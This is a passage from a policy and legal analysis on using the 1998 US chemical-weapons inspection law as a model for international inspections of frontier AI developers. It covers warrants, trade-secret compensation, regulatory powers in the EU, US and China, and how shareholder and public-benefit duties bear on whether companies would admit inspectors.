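If the statement covers everything on the Act's list, the judge must issue the warrant promptly, and normally hears only the government's side. An owner who refuses consent therefore gains a short delay and a written limit on the search, but has little chance of keeping the inspectors out.

Once a judge has issued the warrant, wilfully keeping inspectors out is illegal. The 1998 Act set a civil penalty of up to $25,000 for each day of obstruction and up to $5,000 for each failure to keep or provide records. Someone who knowingly breaks these rules can also go to prison for up to a year. The fines would be trivial for a large AI developer, since a company with $50 billion in yearly revenue takes in $25,000 about every 16 seconds. An AI law would need fines proportional to revenue, or would have to rely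 on the threat of prison and on court orders, which the Act also allows.

The Act also makes consent easier to give. An FBI agent must accompany each inspection team, but nobody from the federal agencies for environmental protection or workplace safety may join, so an owner who consents need not worry that one of their officials will notice a missing guard rail and issue a fine. The company can help prepare for negotiations over a facility agreement and, as far as practicable, observe them. It also receives the OPCW's final report and has at least seven working days to comment.

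Inspectors may not look at financial, pricing, personnel or research data unless the Convention requires it. An AI law could easily copy the first three exclusions, but excluding research data would defeat many AI inspections, because the records of a training run are research data.

American companies also have to worry that a competitor could use the Freedom of Information Act to request what they tell the government. The 1998 Act exempts confidential business information collected under the Convention from such requests. The government can still pass it to the OPCW, to other member states under the Convention's rules, to congressional committees and to agencies enforcing the law. It can also disclose information in the national interest. A 1999 White House order gives that decision to the National Authority, in coordination with other agencies. The company normally gets 30 days' notice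 and can demand a hearing. A federal official who wilfully leaks protected information faces up to five years in prison. The Act also covers leaks by OPCW employees, but their immunity would first have to be lifted.

### Searching an owner whom nobody suspects

Congress built the Act around warrants because the Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches and requires warrants to rest on "probable cause". In a criminal case, this means evidence that someone has probably broken the law. A routine OPCW inspection is not based on such evidence.

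The Supreme Court had already faced this problem in *Marshall v. Barlow's, Inc*. An inspector from the federal workplace safety agency had asked to look around Bill Barlow's electrical and plumbing business in Idaho. By the Court's account, Barlow asked whether anyone had complained about his company. The inspector said no, and explained that its name had simply come up in the agency's selection process. Barlow asked for a warrant. The inspector could not produce one, so Barlow refused to let him into the area where employees worked.

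In 1978 the Court ruled for Barlow. Inspectors needed a warrant if the owner refused them entry, but they could get one without suspecting him of anything, by showing a judge that the agency had chosen the business under reasonable, neutral standards. The 1998 Act follows this closely. The OPCW's weighted lottery, which exists to spread inspections sensibly, also provides the neutral standard that an American judge needs.

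In *Fourth Amendment Issues Raised by Chemical Weapons* (1996), testimony to a Senate subcommittee, the Justice Department used *Barlow's* to defend the Chemical Weapons Convention. It expected most owners to consent and added that chemical companies can expect less privacy because environmental and safety laws already regulate them heavily. AI developers face much less regulation, so this second argument would not apply to them. But the Court in *Barlow's* allowed warrants without suspicion even though it refused to treat ordinary businesses as closely regulated. A law under which inspectors visited every developer above a compute threshold would probably be neutral enough to support such warrants.

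Challenge inspections are harder to reconcile with the Fourth Amendment because they start from an accusation. The Justice Department thought an administrative warrant would be enough for a declared plant but that an undeclared site might require a criminal warrant. Congress was stricter and required a criminal warrant for every challenge inspection that an owner refuses. The President had already made the same commitment, which appears in *House Document 105-77*.

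If the accusing state's evidence is too thin for a criminal warrant, or too secret to show to an American judge, the inspection might never happen. The Justice Department pointed out that the United States would still be complying with the Convention, which lets a state take account of its constitutional rules on searches. A government can therefore comply even if inspectors never get in, which is unlikely to reassure a rival suspicious enough to demand an inspection.

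*Barlow's* did not settle whether a neutral selection rule is enough to justify a warrant for resident observers at an AI company. A warrant under the 1998 Act specifies what inspectors may examine and when they must finish. Observers who spent a year reading staff messages would be doing something closer to surveillance, and a court might require more than a neutral selection rule.

The government could try to avoid the question by making access a condition of federal contracts, which many AI companies want. Congress ruled this out for chemicals in the 1998 Act, which bars the government from requiring anyone to give up a constitutional right connected with the Convention to get a federal contract or benefit. An AI law could omit that protection, but courts also limit which rights a government can demand in exchange for a benefit.

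### What the United States kept back

The U.S. Senate (1997) attached 28 conditions when it approved the Convention. One forbids transferring any sample collected in the United States to a foreign laboratory. Congress repeated this ban in the 1998 Act and also let the President deny a request to inspect any facility if he determines that the inspection may threaten national security. The debate was about challenge inspections, but the wording is broad enough to also cover routine visits.

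Both provisions drew criticism at the time. Issues in Science and Technology objected that the presidential veto contradicted the country's promise to accept challenge inspections anywhere on its territory at any time. The Congressional Research Service (2002) reported that supporters of the Convention feared other states would copy the American limits and weaken the treaty. The Senate's conditions also require the President to urgently seek a challenge inspection in another member state if its violation threatens American security, even though he may refuse one in the United States.

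The ban on exporting samples has a narrower effect. If an American sample needs analysis away from the plant, it must go to OPCW-approved laboratories in the United States, which are under the jurisdiction of the government whose compliance is in question. The rule protects trade secrets, such as the makeup of a catalyst, from foreign chemists, but it also removes some of the independence that off-site testing is meant to provide.

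It is hard to say how much damage these limits have done. No state has ever requested a challenge inspection of the United States, and routine inspections of American plants have continued. The President's veto may have discouraged requests, but states have not challenged countries without such a veto either.

The same veto would weaken an AI treaty much more. Most chemical plants have little to do with national security, so a president would struggle to justify keeping inspectors out of an ink factory. But almost any visit to a frontier AI developer could plausibly "pose a threat to the national security interests of the United States", as the Act puts it. A treaty could limit the veto to military projects named in advance, or require a government that used it to offer other evidence within a few days. A ban on taking model weights or logs abroad would do less harm than the veto, because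 inspectors could run their tests inside the country if they trusted the computers there.

### Trade secrets as property

The Fifth Amendment forbids the government to take private property for public use without "just compensation". This protects a company against an inspector who leaks its trade secrets only if those secrets are property, and the Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.* (1984) that they can be.

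Monsanto had to give the Environmental Protection Agency safety data on its pesticides before it could sell them. It had spent more than $23 million producing the data. The law allowed the Agency to use one company's data when considering a competitor's application, and to publish some of the data. Monsanto argued that this took its property.

The Court agreed that the data could be property, because much of a trade secret's value comes from keeping it from others. But whether Monsanto was owed compensation depended on what it could expect under the law when it submitted the data. Between 1972 and 1978, the law guaranteed secrecy for data that companies marked as trade secrets, so disclosing data submitted in those years could be a taking. Monsanto had no such guarantee before 1972. After 1978, it knew the government might use or disclose its data, and it submitted them anyway in exchange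 for permission to sell its products. The Court also refused to block disclosure in advance, since Monsanto could sue for compensation afterwards.

A promise of confidentiality therefore strengthens an owner's claim. A chemical company that admits OPCW inspectors has such promises in both the Convention and the 1998 Act. Congress could weaken AI developers' claims by warning them that inspectors might share what they learn, and by making disclosure a condition of a licence to sell advanced models. Developers would then oppose the law much more strongly, and courts might strike it down. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Court said that permission to sell a hazardous pesticide is a benefit that the government may exchange for information, but that permission to sell raisins is not. A model that can help design weapons seems closer to the pesticide, though many of its uses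 are harmless.

The 1998 Act spares chemical companies much of this argument by setting out how they can claim compensation. If an OPCW inspector's actions take a company's property, the law treats those actions as actions of the United States, and the company can sue in the Court of Federal Claims. The company must first give the National Authority a year's notice, during which the government seeks redress through diplomacy and the Convention's own procedures.

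At trial, the company must present enough initial evidence that an inspector took or disclosed its information without authorisation. The government must then disprove the claim, which considerably helps a company that cannot know what an inspector said to whom. The court must consider how valuable the information was, whether it was already available, and whether the same technology appeared elsewhere within a reasonable time after the inspection. The company can also bring an ordinary claim for damages, against which the government cannot plead immunity, and can sue a foreign competitor that used the secret.

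The government is then supposed to recover its money. For at least ten years, it must impose sanctions on the inspector and on any foreign company that knowingly encouraged the leak. The sanctions include freezing their American assets and cutting off bank loans. A foreign government that encouraged the leak faces at least five years of sanctions, unless the President waives them for national security reasons. Any of them can have the sanctions suspended by paying full compensation.

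### Who would pay for a leak

Suppose an inspector sells the Ohio plant's catalyst recipe to a foreign competitor, and a court values the loss at $50 million. The US Treasury pays the company. The OPCW is not liable, and Andersson Sundén and colleagues estimate that an inspector's total pay over seven years is at most $910,000, less than 2% of the loss. The United States could recover more from the competitor, but only if someone can identify it and it has assets within reach or wants to do business in the United States.

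As further pressure on the OPCW, the Senate required the United States to withhold half its yearly contribution if the Director-General does not waive the inspector's immunity within 270 days of the President's report to Congress. The withholding continues until he waives immunity or the injured company is satisfied. The Senate capped the contribution at $25 million a year, before adjustment for inflation, so at the original cap the United States could withhold at most $12.5 million, none of which would go to the company.

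Suppose an AI inspector leaks the weights and training methods of a leading model, a court values the loss at $50 billion, and the same rules apply. The table assumes that the Treasury pays in full and recovers nothing, and that the United States has 340 million residents.

| | Chemical firm | AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| Loss, paid by the Treasury | $50 million | $50 billion |
| Cost per US resident | 15 cents | $147 |
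| Share covered by an inspector's entire seven-year pay | 1.8% | 0.0018% |
| Years of withheld contributions needed to equal the loss | 4 | 4,000 |

The government could treat the larger sum as an insurance risk. If each of five developers had a 1 in 1,000 chance of such a leak each year, the expected cost would be $250 million a year. At 1 in 100, it would be $2.5 billion. Nobody knows which figure is closer, because no international inspector has ever worked inside an AI developer. Congress could not solve the problem by capping payments, because the Constitution requires just compensation for whatever the government takes.

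The award might be much less than the amount the developer claims. If a rival would have discovered the same method on its own eight months later, the developer has lost an eight-month lead, not the method's whole value. If similar technology appears elsewhere, either side could cite it, as evidence of a leak or as evidence that the idea was already circulating. Theft of weights would be easier to prove than theft of an idea, because a copied model can be compared directly with the original.

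Compensation protects a company by moving its risk to the state. That risk is small for a chemical plant, but a government that stood to lose $50 billion would have a strong reason to object to an inspector's questions, limit access or use its veto. A generous compensation law could therefore make companies more willing to admit inspectors and the government less willing to let them in.

### What governments can compel from AI developers today

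The European Union has the strongest explicit power over frontier models. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can evaluate a general-purpose model to investigate systemic risks, or when the developer's documents don't settle whether it complies with the law. The Commission may appoint independent experts and demand access to the model, including its source code. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $50 billion in revenue, the fine could reach $1.5 billion, compared with $25,000 a day under the American chemical law.

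The Commission and its experts must protect trade secrets and source code. They may share confidential information with regulators in other countries if an agreement guarantees adequate protection. This could let a foreign regulator see some results, but would not give it a right to take part in the evaluation. The Commission might be able to appoint a treaty inspector as one of its experts, although the evaluation would still have to serve the purposes of the AI Act. Most leading developers are based outside the EU, and while the Commission can make access to a model a condition of selling it in Europe, it cannot send anyone into an office in San Francisco.

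American states have moved ahead of Congress in regulating AI developers. California requires large developers to file reports, and Illinois has passed an audit law that lets it check whether a company is following its own safety plans. But Illinois cannot use these audits to carry out an international commitment, because the US Constitution forbids states to make treaties, and Illinois has no authority to decide which foreign officials may see a developer's secrets.

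At the federal level, the main arrangement is voluntary. Six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI, now part of SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) says it is one page long. The companies promised to monitor their models for dangerous behaviour, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an outside auditor, and have a committee of independent directors review the audits and enforce repairs. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes that the Accord has no formal enforcement mechanism, though President Trump called it "morally binding".

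The Accord has since gained some deadlines. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies agreed on 3 December to hire their auditors by the end of the year. They are also to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, and aim to have their board committees meet by then. These dates will make it easier to check whether a company has kept its promises. But each company hires its own auditor, and the Accord gives the government no right to enter. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that Washington is considering whether to give the agreement legal force. That would require each company to hire an auditor, but not to admit one chosen by anyone else.

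Other federal powers are narrower. A presidential order of June 2026 set up a system for government checks before a model's release, but participation is also voluntary. The Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, is investigating several AI companies, and Baker Botts expects it to compel testimony and documents. Such an investigation can make a company disclose much about its past conduct, but it does not create a standing right to watch training, least of all for a foreign inspector.

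The Defense Production Act, a Cold War law for securing military supplies, comes closer to letting the government make companies admit inspectors. President Biden used it in 2023 to order developers to report their largest training runs, but President Trump cancelled the order in January 2025. The law also authorizes inspections of company premises, but Congress has to renew it periodically. A developer would have a good argument that Congress never meant the law to be used to admit international inspectors.

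In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill that would require developers of advanced AI to take part in a federal testing programme and hand over code, training data and model weights on request. Such a law would give the American government the access that an AI treaty presupposes, but it would still need a clause admitting foreign inspectors. According to the law firm Baker Botts, the administration has repeatedly rejected sweeping federal legislation.

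China's government has wider powers over its companies. Its 2023 rules on generative AI require providers to cooperate with official inspections and explain their training data and algorithms when asked. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations to assist state intelligence work. China also lets OPCW inspectors into its chemical plants, so it has experience making companies admit an international body.

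None of these Chinese laws gives a foreign AI inspector a right of entry, and the Data Security Law of 2021 forbids companies to give data stored in China to foreign courts or law enforcement without official approval. But the government could grant that approval and order a company to cooperate. An American official would worry more about whether Beijing would use the same power to order a developer to hide something than about whether it could make the developer admit inspectors.

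### Whether a government could keep the promise now

If a developer consented, the United States could admit international observers almost at once, because consent removes the need for a warrant. The evaluators' 2026 contracts show that developers will accept outsiders on terms they like. The government would still have to deal with export controls, because showing controlled technology to a foreign national can count as exporting it, even inside the United States. The Bureau of Industry and Security similarly bars companies from revealing technology on the military export list to OPCW inspectors without government authorisation.

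Access of this kind would last only as long as the company consented to it. A developer could withdraw its consent months later, perhaps just as it began the training run that most worried the other side, and the government would have no AI law under which to get a warrant. The government could therefore keep the commitment it had signed only if the company cooperated.

The European Union could keep a promise to have experts it appoints examine models sold in its market, but not a promise to place observers inside the companies that make them. China could probably keep a promise of physical access if its leaders wanted to, but foreign governments would find it hard to tell whether China had kept it.

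The 1998 Act is a workable model for the law the United States lacks. Congress could reuse its system of notice, consent and warrants with few changes, but would have to write new rules on research data, resident observers, fines and compensation, and decide how far to limit the President's veto. The Constitution seems to allow short inspections under neutral rules. Until Congress acts, a president who promised China that inspectors would enter OpenAI or Anthropic would be relying on the consent of companies whose directors also have duties to shareholders.

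## Shareholder interests and the consent of an industry

Companies have a lot of influence over whether a government legally requires them to admit inspectors. The US Senate approved the Chemical Weapons Convention in April 1997 by 74 votes to 26, seven more than the two-thirds it needed, and the chemical industry's support made it easier for doubtful senators to vote yes. The directors of an AI developer would have to decide whether to support a similar treaty, and their shareholders would want to know the reasons for that decision.

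### Why chemical companies accepted inspectors

In 1993 the Office of Technology Assessment, a research office of the US Congress, studied how the treaty would affect American companies. Its report, *The Chemical Weapons Convention*, found that the major chemical companies supported the ban and thought it worth some extra regulation. They worried most about losing trade secrets, because the inspectors might include citizens of rival countries. The report concluded that companies could manage this risk with preparation, and that inspections "may only marginally increase the threat" because there were already many other ways to spy on a company. Reviewers from Du Pont, Dow and two trade associations commented on the study, so it may reflect the views of large companies better than those of small ones.

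The industry had also helped shape the rules. Trade associations sent experts to meet the negotiators in Geneva, and in 1989 company representatives joined officials from more than 60 countries at a conference in Canberra, where the industry publicly backed a ban. Governments held trial inspections at working plants, which showed owners what a visiting chemist could learn and which precautions worked. The treaty included many of the protections companies wanted, including advance notice, time limits and the right to cover sensitive equipment.

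Trade gave companies a more direct reason to support the treaty. Three years after it took effect, members had to stop trading Schedule 2 chemicals with countries that had not joined. American companies would therefore have lost customers abroad if the Senate had refused to ratify. The Office of Technology Assessment thought the treaty might eventually loosen some American export controls on sales to other members.

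The chemical industry also had its reputation to consider. A leak from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people in 1984, and Western companies had supplied materials and equipment to the chemical weapons programmes of Iraq and Libya. Supporting a ban was a way for the industry to distance itself from both.

At Senate hearings in April 1997, Fred Webber, president of the Chemical Manufacturers Association, said that staying out of the treaty could cost American companies $600 million a year in exports. This was only about 1% of the industry's roughly $60 billion in annual exports. Trade alone probably doesn't explain the industry's support, although the losses would have fallen heavily on some companies.

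Kevin Kearns, whose US Business and Industrial Council represented many smaller manufacturers, opposed the treaty at the same hearings. The Office of Technology Assessment had found that the paperwork would burden small companies proportionately more. FindLaw's *The Chemical Weapons Convention*, a law firm's 1997 advice to its clients, warned that the treaty would affect thousands of companies, including makers of ballpoint pens. It also described better protection of business secrets as a concession made during ratification. The industry's consent was thus partly the result of bargaining. Congress later added a right to compensation for leaks.

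These companies also lost very little business under the treaty, because they did not sell chemical weapons. A ban on certain training runs, however, would restrict AI developers' core business.

### The biological protocol that failed

The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. From 1995 to 2001, its members negotiated a protocol that would have added declarations, short visits to randomly chosen sites, and investigations of suspected violations. In July 2001 the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, announced that the United States could not support the text even with changes. He said the protocol would put national security and confidential business information at risk and would do little to catch countries that cheated.

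The Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America, the drug industry's main lobby group, had opposed routine visits but accepted that inspectors might investigate a specific accusation. Several reasons might explain why drug companies resisted an arrangement that chemical companies had accepted.

Drug companies may have had more to lose. Some make medicines with specially developed microbes, and a thief who took a few living cells could grow more. A bacterium that divides every 30 minutes produces about a million descendants in ten hours. A production strain is like a set of model weights in that a small stolen copy can spare a thief years of research.

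But the difference in secrets can't be the whole explanation. American drug companies already let the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) inspect their factories and production records, and some pharmaceutical plants are subject to OPCW inspection. European governments supported the biological protocol even though their own drug companies had similar secrets. The FDA is an imperfect comparison because it is a domestic agency that decides whether a company may sell its products, but its inspections show that drug companies will open their plants when they get something valuable in return.

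Consultation may also have made a difference. American chemical companies had taken part in trial inspections and had years to suggest improvements. Several governments held trial visits at biological sites, but American drug companies had much less experience with them. It is hard to tell whether consultation led to consent or the reverse, because a company with less to fear from inspectors is also more willing to help design the inspections.

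The American government had its own reasons to reject the protocol. In September 2001 the New York Times revealed secret biodefence projects, including one in which the CIA had built and tested a model of a Soviet germ bomb. Inspectors might have asked awkward questions about such work. Officials also doubted that inspections would work. Chemical inspectors can look for missing material, but that check is less useful for bacteria, because a government can grow a dangerous quantity from a tiny sample and destroy it before a visit.

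The government's attitude seems to explain the protocol's failure best. If trade secrets had been the main obstacle, the United States could have asked for stronger protections, as the Senate did with the chemical treaty. Instead, the government refused to support the text even with changes. The drug companies' opposition still mattered because it left the protocol without a powerful supporter in Washington. An AI treaty could fail in the same way if developers objected to inspectors and the government was already looking for a reason to refuse.

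### What shareholders can and cannot claim

Shareholders own a company, but its directors run it. In Delaware, where many large American companies are registered, directors must act loyally and make informed decisions. Courts rarely overturn a decision that meets these conditions, even if it loses money. Shareholders can vote for directors, propose resolutions, sell their shares or, in some cases, sue.

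| What the company does | What a shareholder can claim |
|---|---|
| Admits inspectors because a valid law requires it | Almost nothing, even if the inspection is expensive |
| Admits observers voluntarily | That the directors were disloyal or uninformed, which is hard to prove |
| Knowingly keeps inspectors out in breach of the law | That the directors broke their duty and should repay the company's losses |
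| Lobbies against an inspection bill or challenges it in court | Very little, if the directors reasonably think this serves the company |
| Misleads investors about an important inspection finding | Losses suffered by investors who relied on the share price |

Directors may not knowingly make a company break the law, even for profit. Suppose hosting inspectors would cost a developer $500 million a year, and the fine for refusing was $25,000 a day, as it was under the 1998 chemical weapons law. Refusing would cost only about $9 million a year, but shareholders could not demand that the directors refuse and pay the fine, and could sue directors who did.

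Shareholder interests matter most before a law passes and when the law leaves the company a choice. Directors can hire lobbyists, ask a court to strike down a law, or offer observers less access than they requested. The Office of Technology Assessment warned in 1993 that lawsuits by chemical companies could seriously delay the Chemical Weapons Convention, and advised Congress to settle the constitutional questions in the implementing law. AI developers have much more money for lawsuits than those companies did, and much more at stake.

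### What public-benefit status changes

Anthropic and OpenAI are public benefit corporations. Delaware law requires the directors of such a company to balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company affects, and a public purpose named in its charter. Anthropic's stated purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity.

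In *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026), Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis used the sale of Twitter to explain how directors' duties differ between an ordinary corporation and a public benefit corporation. Gadinis said Twitter's directors had a duty to accept Elon Musk's very high offer even if they thought he was the wrong person to control the company, whereas the directors of a public benefit corporation can give more weight to the public consequences.

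Public-benefit status matters less for admitting observers, because directors of an ordinary company could also admit them voluntarily on the grounds that avoiding a disaster or winning customers' trust is good for business. The status helps most when directors want to do something that will probably never pay for itself, such as abandoning a profitable model.

It also gives the public little power to insist on anything. People harmed by an AI system cannot sue the directors for neglecting the public purpose. Only shareholders can, and in a listed company they must own at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. At Anthropic's offering price of $83, $2 million bought about 24,000 shares, so many investment funds could qualify. But they would have to show that the directors had a conflict of interest, had not informed themselves, or had made a choice that no sensible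 person would approve. A shareholder who sued Anthropic for admitting too many or too few observers would probably lose.

These companies' decisions will therefore depend mainly on who controls their boards. At Anthropic, control is divided between the founders and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of five trustees with no financial stake in the company. The seven founders have 50.1% of the votes on most matters, so together they can defeat a proposal that every other shareholder supports. According to Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*, which summarises an Associated Press story, the trust fills three of the seven board seats and shareholders elect another three. The trust also nominates the seventh director, which would give it a majority of the seats, but the nominee needs the consent of a committee that the founders are likely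 to control.

If the founders and the trust disagreed about inspectors, the seventh director could have the deciding vote. International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident* reports that the company cancels the founders' special share without payment after a 450-day transition, which begins once the group holding the share has had fewer than three founders for 90 consecutive days. A foreign government could then be dealing with a very different set of decision-makers from those who had agreed to admit observers.

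OpenAI's arrangement is stricter on paper. Since OpenAI restructured in October 2025, the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation has appointed the business's directors and can remove them. A committee of the Foundation can also stop the release of a model. OpenAI promised Delaware's attorney general that, on safety and security, the directors would consider only the company's mission, not shareholders' financial interests. A director could therefore argue that a shareholder's lost profits are not a valid reason to refuse a safety inspection. But the directors would still decide whether a particular inspection improves safety, and they could conclude that the risk of leaks outweighs the benefit.

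### What Anthropic told its investors

Anthropic published its share-offering filing on 26 October 2026, and its shares began trading on 19 November. The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026) calls it the first publicly traded frontier AI company. Google and Meta also train advanced models and were already publicly traded, but Anthropic gets almost all its revenue from AI. A company selling shares has to warn investors about any important risks, so the filing is a useful record of what Anthropic thinks safety measures might cost.

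In its S-1, Anthropic accepts embedded evaluators but does not promise to slow down alone. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as saying that the rest of the company's plan to pace AI development has to apply across the industry. He also thinks it plays down both the danger of AI and Anthropic's willingness to accept real costs for safety. Amodei sounded firmer in a message on the day of the listing, printed in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. He promised to take as long as necessary to be confident that the company's systems were safe, and said it would "not bend to either business or political pressure". Investors can reasonably ask which position the company would follow if a competitor refused to slow down.

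Anthropic has already delayed the first stage of training for a new flagship model by more than a month to better protect the weights from theft, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*. In the filing, Anthropic warns that such pauses could delay revenue and leave it behind its competitors. It also says that its public purpose may lead it to delay or abandon opportunities, even if shareholders lose money in the near term, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*.

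Delays are expensive because customers quickly move to newer models. Models less than six months old produced more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the latest quarter, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. Anthropic would also have to keep paying for computing power during a pause. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) puts its computing commitments at $895.4 billion, of which $69.8 billion, or about $5.8 billion a month, falls due within 12 months. Anthropic could use some of the idle chips to serve customers, so it would not waste the whole amount.

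Shareholders who dislike Anthropic's choices have few ways to change them. In its filing, the company warns that they may find it hard to replace directors and managers (Jarvis, 2026, *Anthropic's 'Existential Risks' Warning Sets Stage For AI IPOs*). This should make it easier for Anthropic to admit observers when investors object, but it also means that investors who wanted more outside scrutiny could not force the company to accept it. Shareholders may have more influence by selling their shares, since a low share price would make it harder for Anthropic to raise money and to keep employees who are paid partly in shares.

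### When an observer knows before the market

Suppose an inspector at a listed developer sees a test result on Monday that may require the company to halt its largest training run. The board confirms the halt on Wednesday and announces it on Friday, and the share price falls from $100 to $95. Based on The Tech Portal's valuation, Anthropic has roughly 13 billion shares, so a fall of this size would wipe out about $66 billion. Anyone who knew about the result on Monday could have made a lot of money by betting against the company.

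Under American securities law, the first question is whether the information is "material", meaning a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. For an event that may not happen, courts weigh its probability and its likely effect. If there was a 20% chance of a halt on Monday, the expected loss was $1 a share, or about $13 billion. The result could therefore be material two days before the board decided anything.

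The law would then affect each of those involved differently:

- **The inspector** could not trade on the information if she had promised to keep it secret. She could also break the law by passing it to a friend who traded, if she gained something from doing so, such as money or the pleasure of making a gift.
- **The company's directors and employees** could not trade until the news was public. Anthropic let employees other than its founders sell up to 10% of their holdings from the first day, so it would have to stop sales by anyone who knew about the halt.
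- **The company** would not always have to publish immediately under federal law, but it could not mislead investors. If it announced on Thursday that training was on schedule, investors who bought shares could sue. Nasdaq's rules also require prompt disclosure of material news except in unusual circumstances.

Another rule, Regulation FD, forbids companies to disclose material information selectively to people who are likely to trade on it, such as fund managers and shareholders. A company could still share that information with an inspector who had agreed to keep it confidential. An inspectorate should also forbid its staff to own shares in AI developers or their main suppliers, since a halt could also move a chip maker's share price.

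An inspector who leaked the result out of alarm would be in a different legal position from one who leaked it for money. In *Dirks v. SEC* (1983), the Supreme Court cleared an analyst who passed on information about fraud at an insurance company, because the former employee who told him wanted to expose the fraud and gained nothing by telling him. An AI inspector who went to the press with similar motives might not be guilty of insider trading, but she would still have broken her secrecy agreement.

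Foreign governments would be the hardest to control. If the inspectorate told Chinese officials about the halt on Wednesday and one of them traded Nasdaq shares through a broker in Hong Kong, American law would cover the trade, but investigators might never identify the official or bring him to court. The simplest remedy is a treaty that requires the company to announce a halt at the same moment as the inspectorate informs the member states, so that nobody outside the company has two days to trade.

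Even the timing of a visit could affect share prices. If inspectors came only when they suspected something, a trader who saw them arrive would have a good reason to sell. Regular visits, or a resident team, would reveal less. The OPCW has little need to worry about this, because investors learn almost nothing about the value of a large chemical company from an inspection of one ink-solvent plant.

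### Which motives AI developers share

AI developers share the chemical industry's wish for equal rules, and may feel it more strongly. Anthropic's filing says that safety measures could slow its progress compared with competitors that don't adopt them. Suppose a developer is 17 weeks ahead of its closest rival, and inspections delay each new model by three weeks. If both companies face the same delay, the lead stays the same. If only the leader does, and the delays add up, the lead falls to five weeks after four models and disappears after six. A binding treaty would remove this disadvantage between the companies it covered, but would leave them worse off if a serious competitor stayed outside.

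Developers also have a legal reason to prefer a binding rule to a private agreement. Competitors that agree among themselves to delay their products risk breaking antitrust law, because the delay may leave customers with less choice and higher prices. They could safely follow a law that imposed the same delay on all of them.

Public distrust might push them in the same direction. *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran, 2026) mentions a lawsuit in which advocacy organisations accuse Anthropic and other developers of knowingly building models that could cause catastrophic harm. Anthropic warns in its filing that opposition to data centres has become better organised. Admitting inspectors might help AI companies by reassuring some of these critics, just as supporting a weapons ban helped chemical companies. But many people object to AI because of its effect on jobs or electricity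 prices, and confirming the size of a training run will not change their minds.

The Chemical Manufacturers Association represented almost 200 companies, so a few objectors could not stop the rest from supporting the treaty. Frontier AI developers are few enough to negotiate in one room, and each could easily check whether the others were accepting inspectors. But if one of five refused, the other four would have good reason to worry about falling behind.

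The biggest difference between chemical companies and AI developers is how much a treaty would hurt their business. Mowshowitz describes Anthropic's core business plan as using AI to build better AI, and the company claims it will lose to its rivals if the plan fails. A treaty that restricted AI systems from directing their own research would directly limit that plan. Chemical companies lost a few customers and spent some time on paperwork, but their main products stayed legal. AI developers also have more to lose from a leak.

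Governments could try to create a trade incentive like the one in the Chemical Weapons Convention, with treaty members agreeing to sell advanced chips only to countries that admitted inspectors. This would put considerable pressure on a developer that relied on imported chips, but much less on one whose country made its own. China is trying to make more of its own chips, so the pressure might weaken by the time a treaty took effect.

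### The developers' case for and against binding inspection

A developer that wants to be careful has strong reasons to support binding inspection. At present, it pays for its own caution while its competitors may benefit. A law would make those competitors share the cost, and would protect the developer's directors from investors who thought they had been too cautious. If the danger is real, shareholders would benefit too, since a serious accident at one company could lead governments to shut down the whole industry. Anthropic warns in its filing that the damages from a catastrophic incident could be too large to insure, according to International Business Times. Inspections might help insurers judge smaller risks, but insurers could not use inspection records to work out how much a catastrophe would cost.

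Amodei's argument for slowing down also depends on other companies joining in. He wrote in September that an extra year or two before models become critically powerful could greatly reduce the risk of something going wrong. A developer that paused alone would gain that time only for its own models.

AI developers could object to inspections because inspectors can't reach all of their competitors. If a rival government hid a laboratory, honest companies would slow down and expose their secrets while the laboratory caught up. Developers could also argue that inspectors might misunderstand an unusual experiment and delay it for weeks, or that officials would keep a rule long after better methods had made it pointless. Smaller companies would also object if every developer needed a compliance team of 20 people, which would be a minor expense for a company with 5,000 employees but a fifth of the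 staff at a company with 100.

David Hsu, a Wharton professor, said in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that Anthropic was asking investors to fund a race to more autonomous AI while admitting that capability could outpace safety. Investors who bought shares on those terms might tolerate inspectors, but they would expect the company to resist rules that helped its rivals. Developers would therefore probably support a treaty only if it bound their main competitors from the start.

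The Chemical Weapons Convention could take effect once any 65 countries had ratified it. An AI treaty could wait until every country with a frontier developer had joined. This would answer the developers' strongest objection, but it would also let any one of those countries block the treaty. A country whose companies were behind might be tempted to block it if it thought those ahead would slow down anyway.
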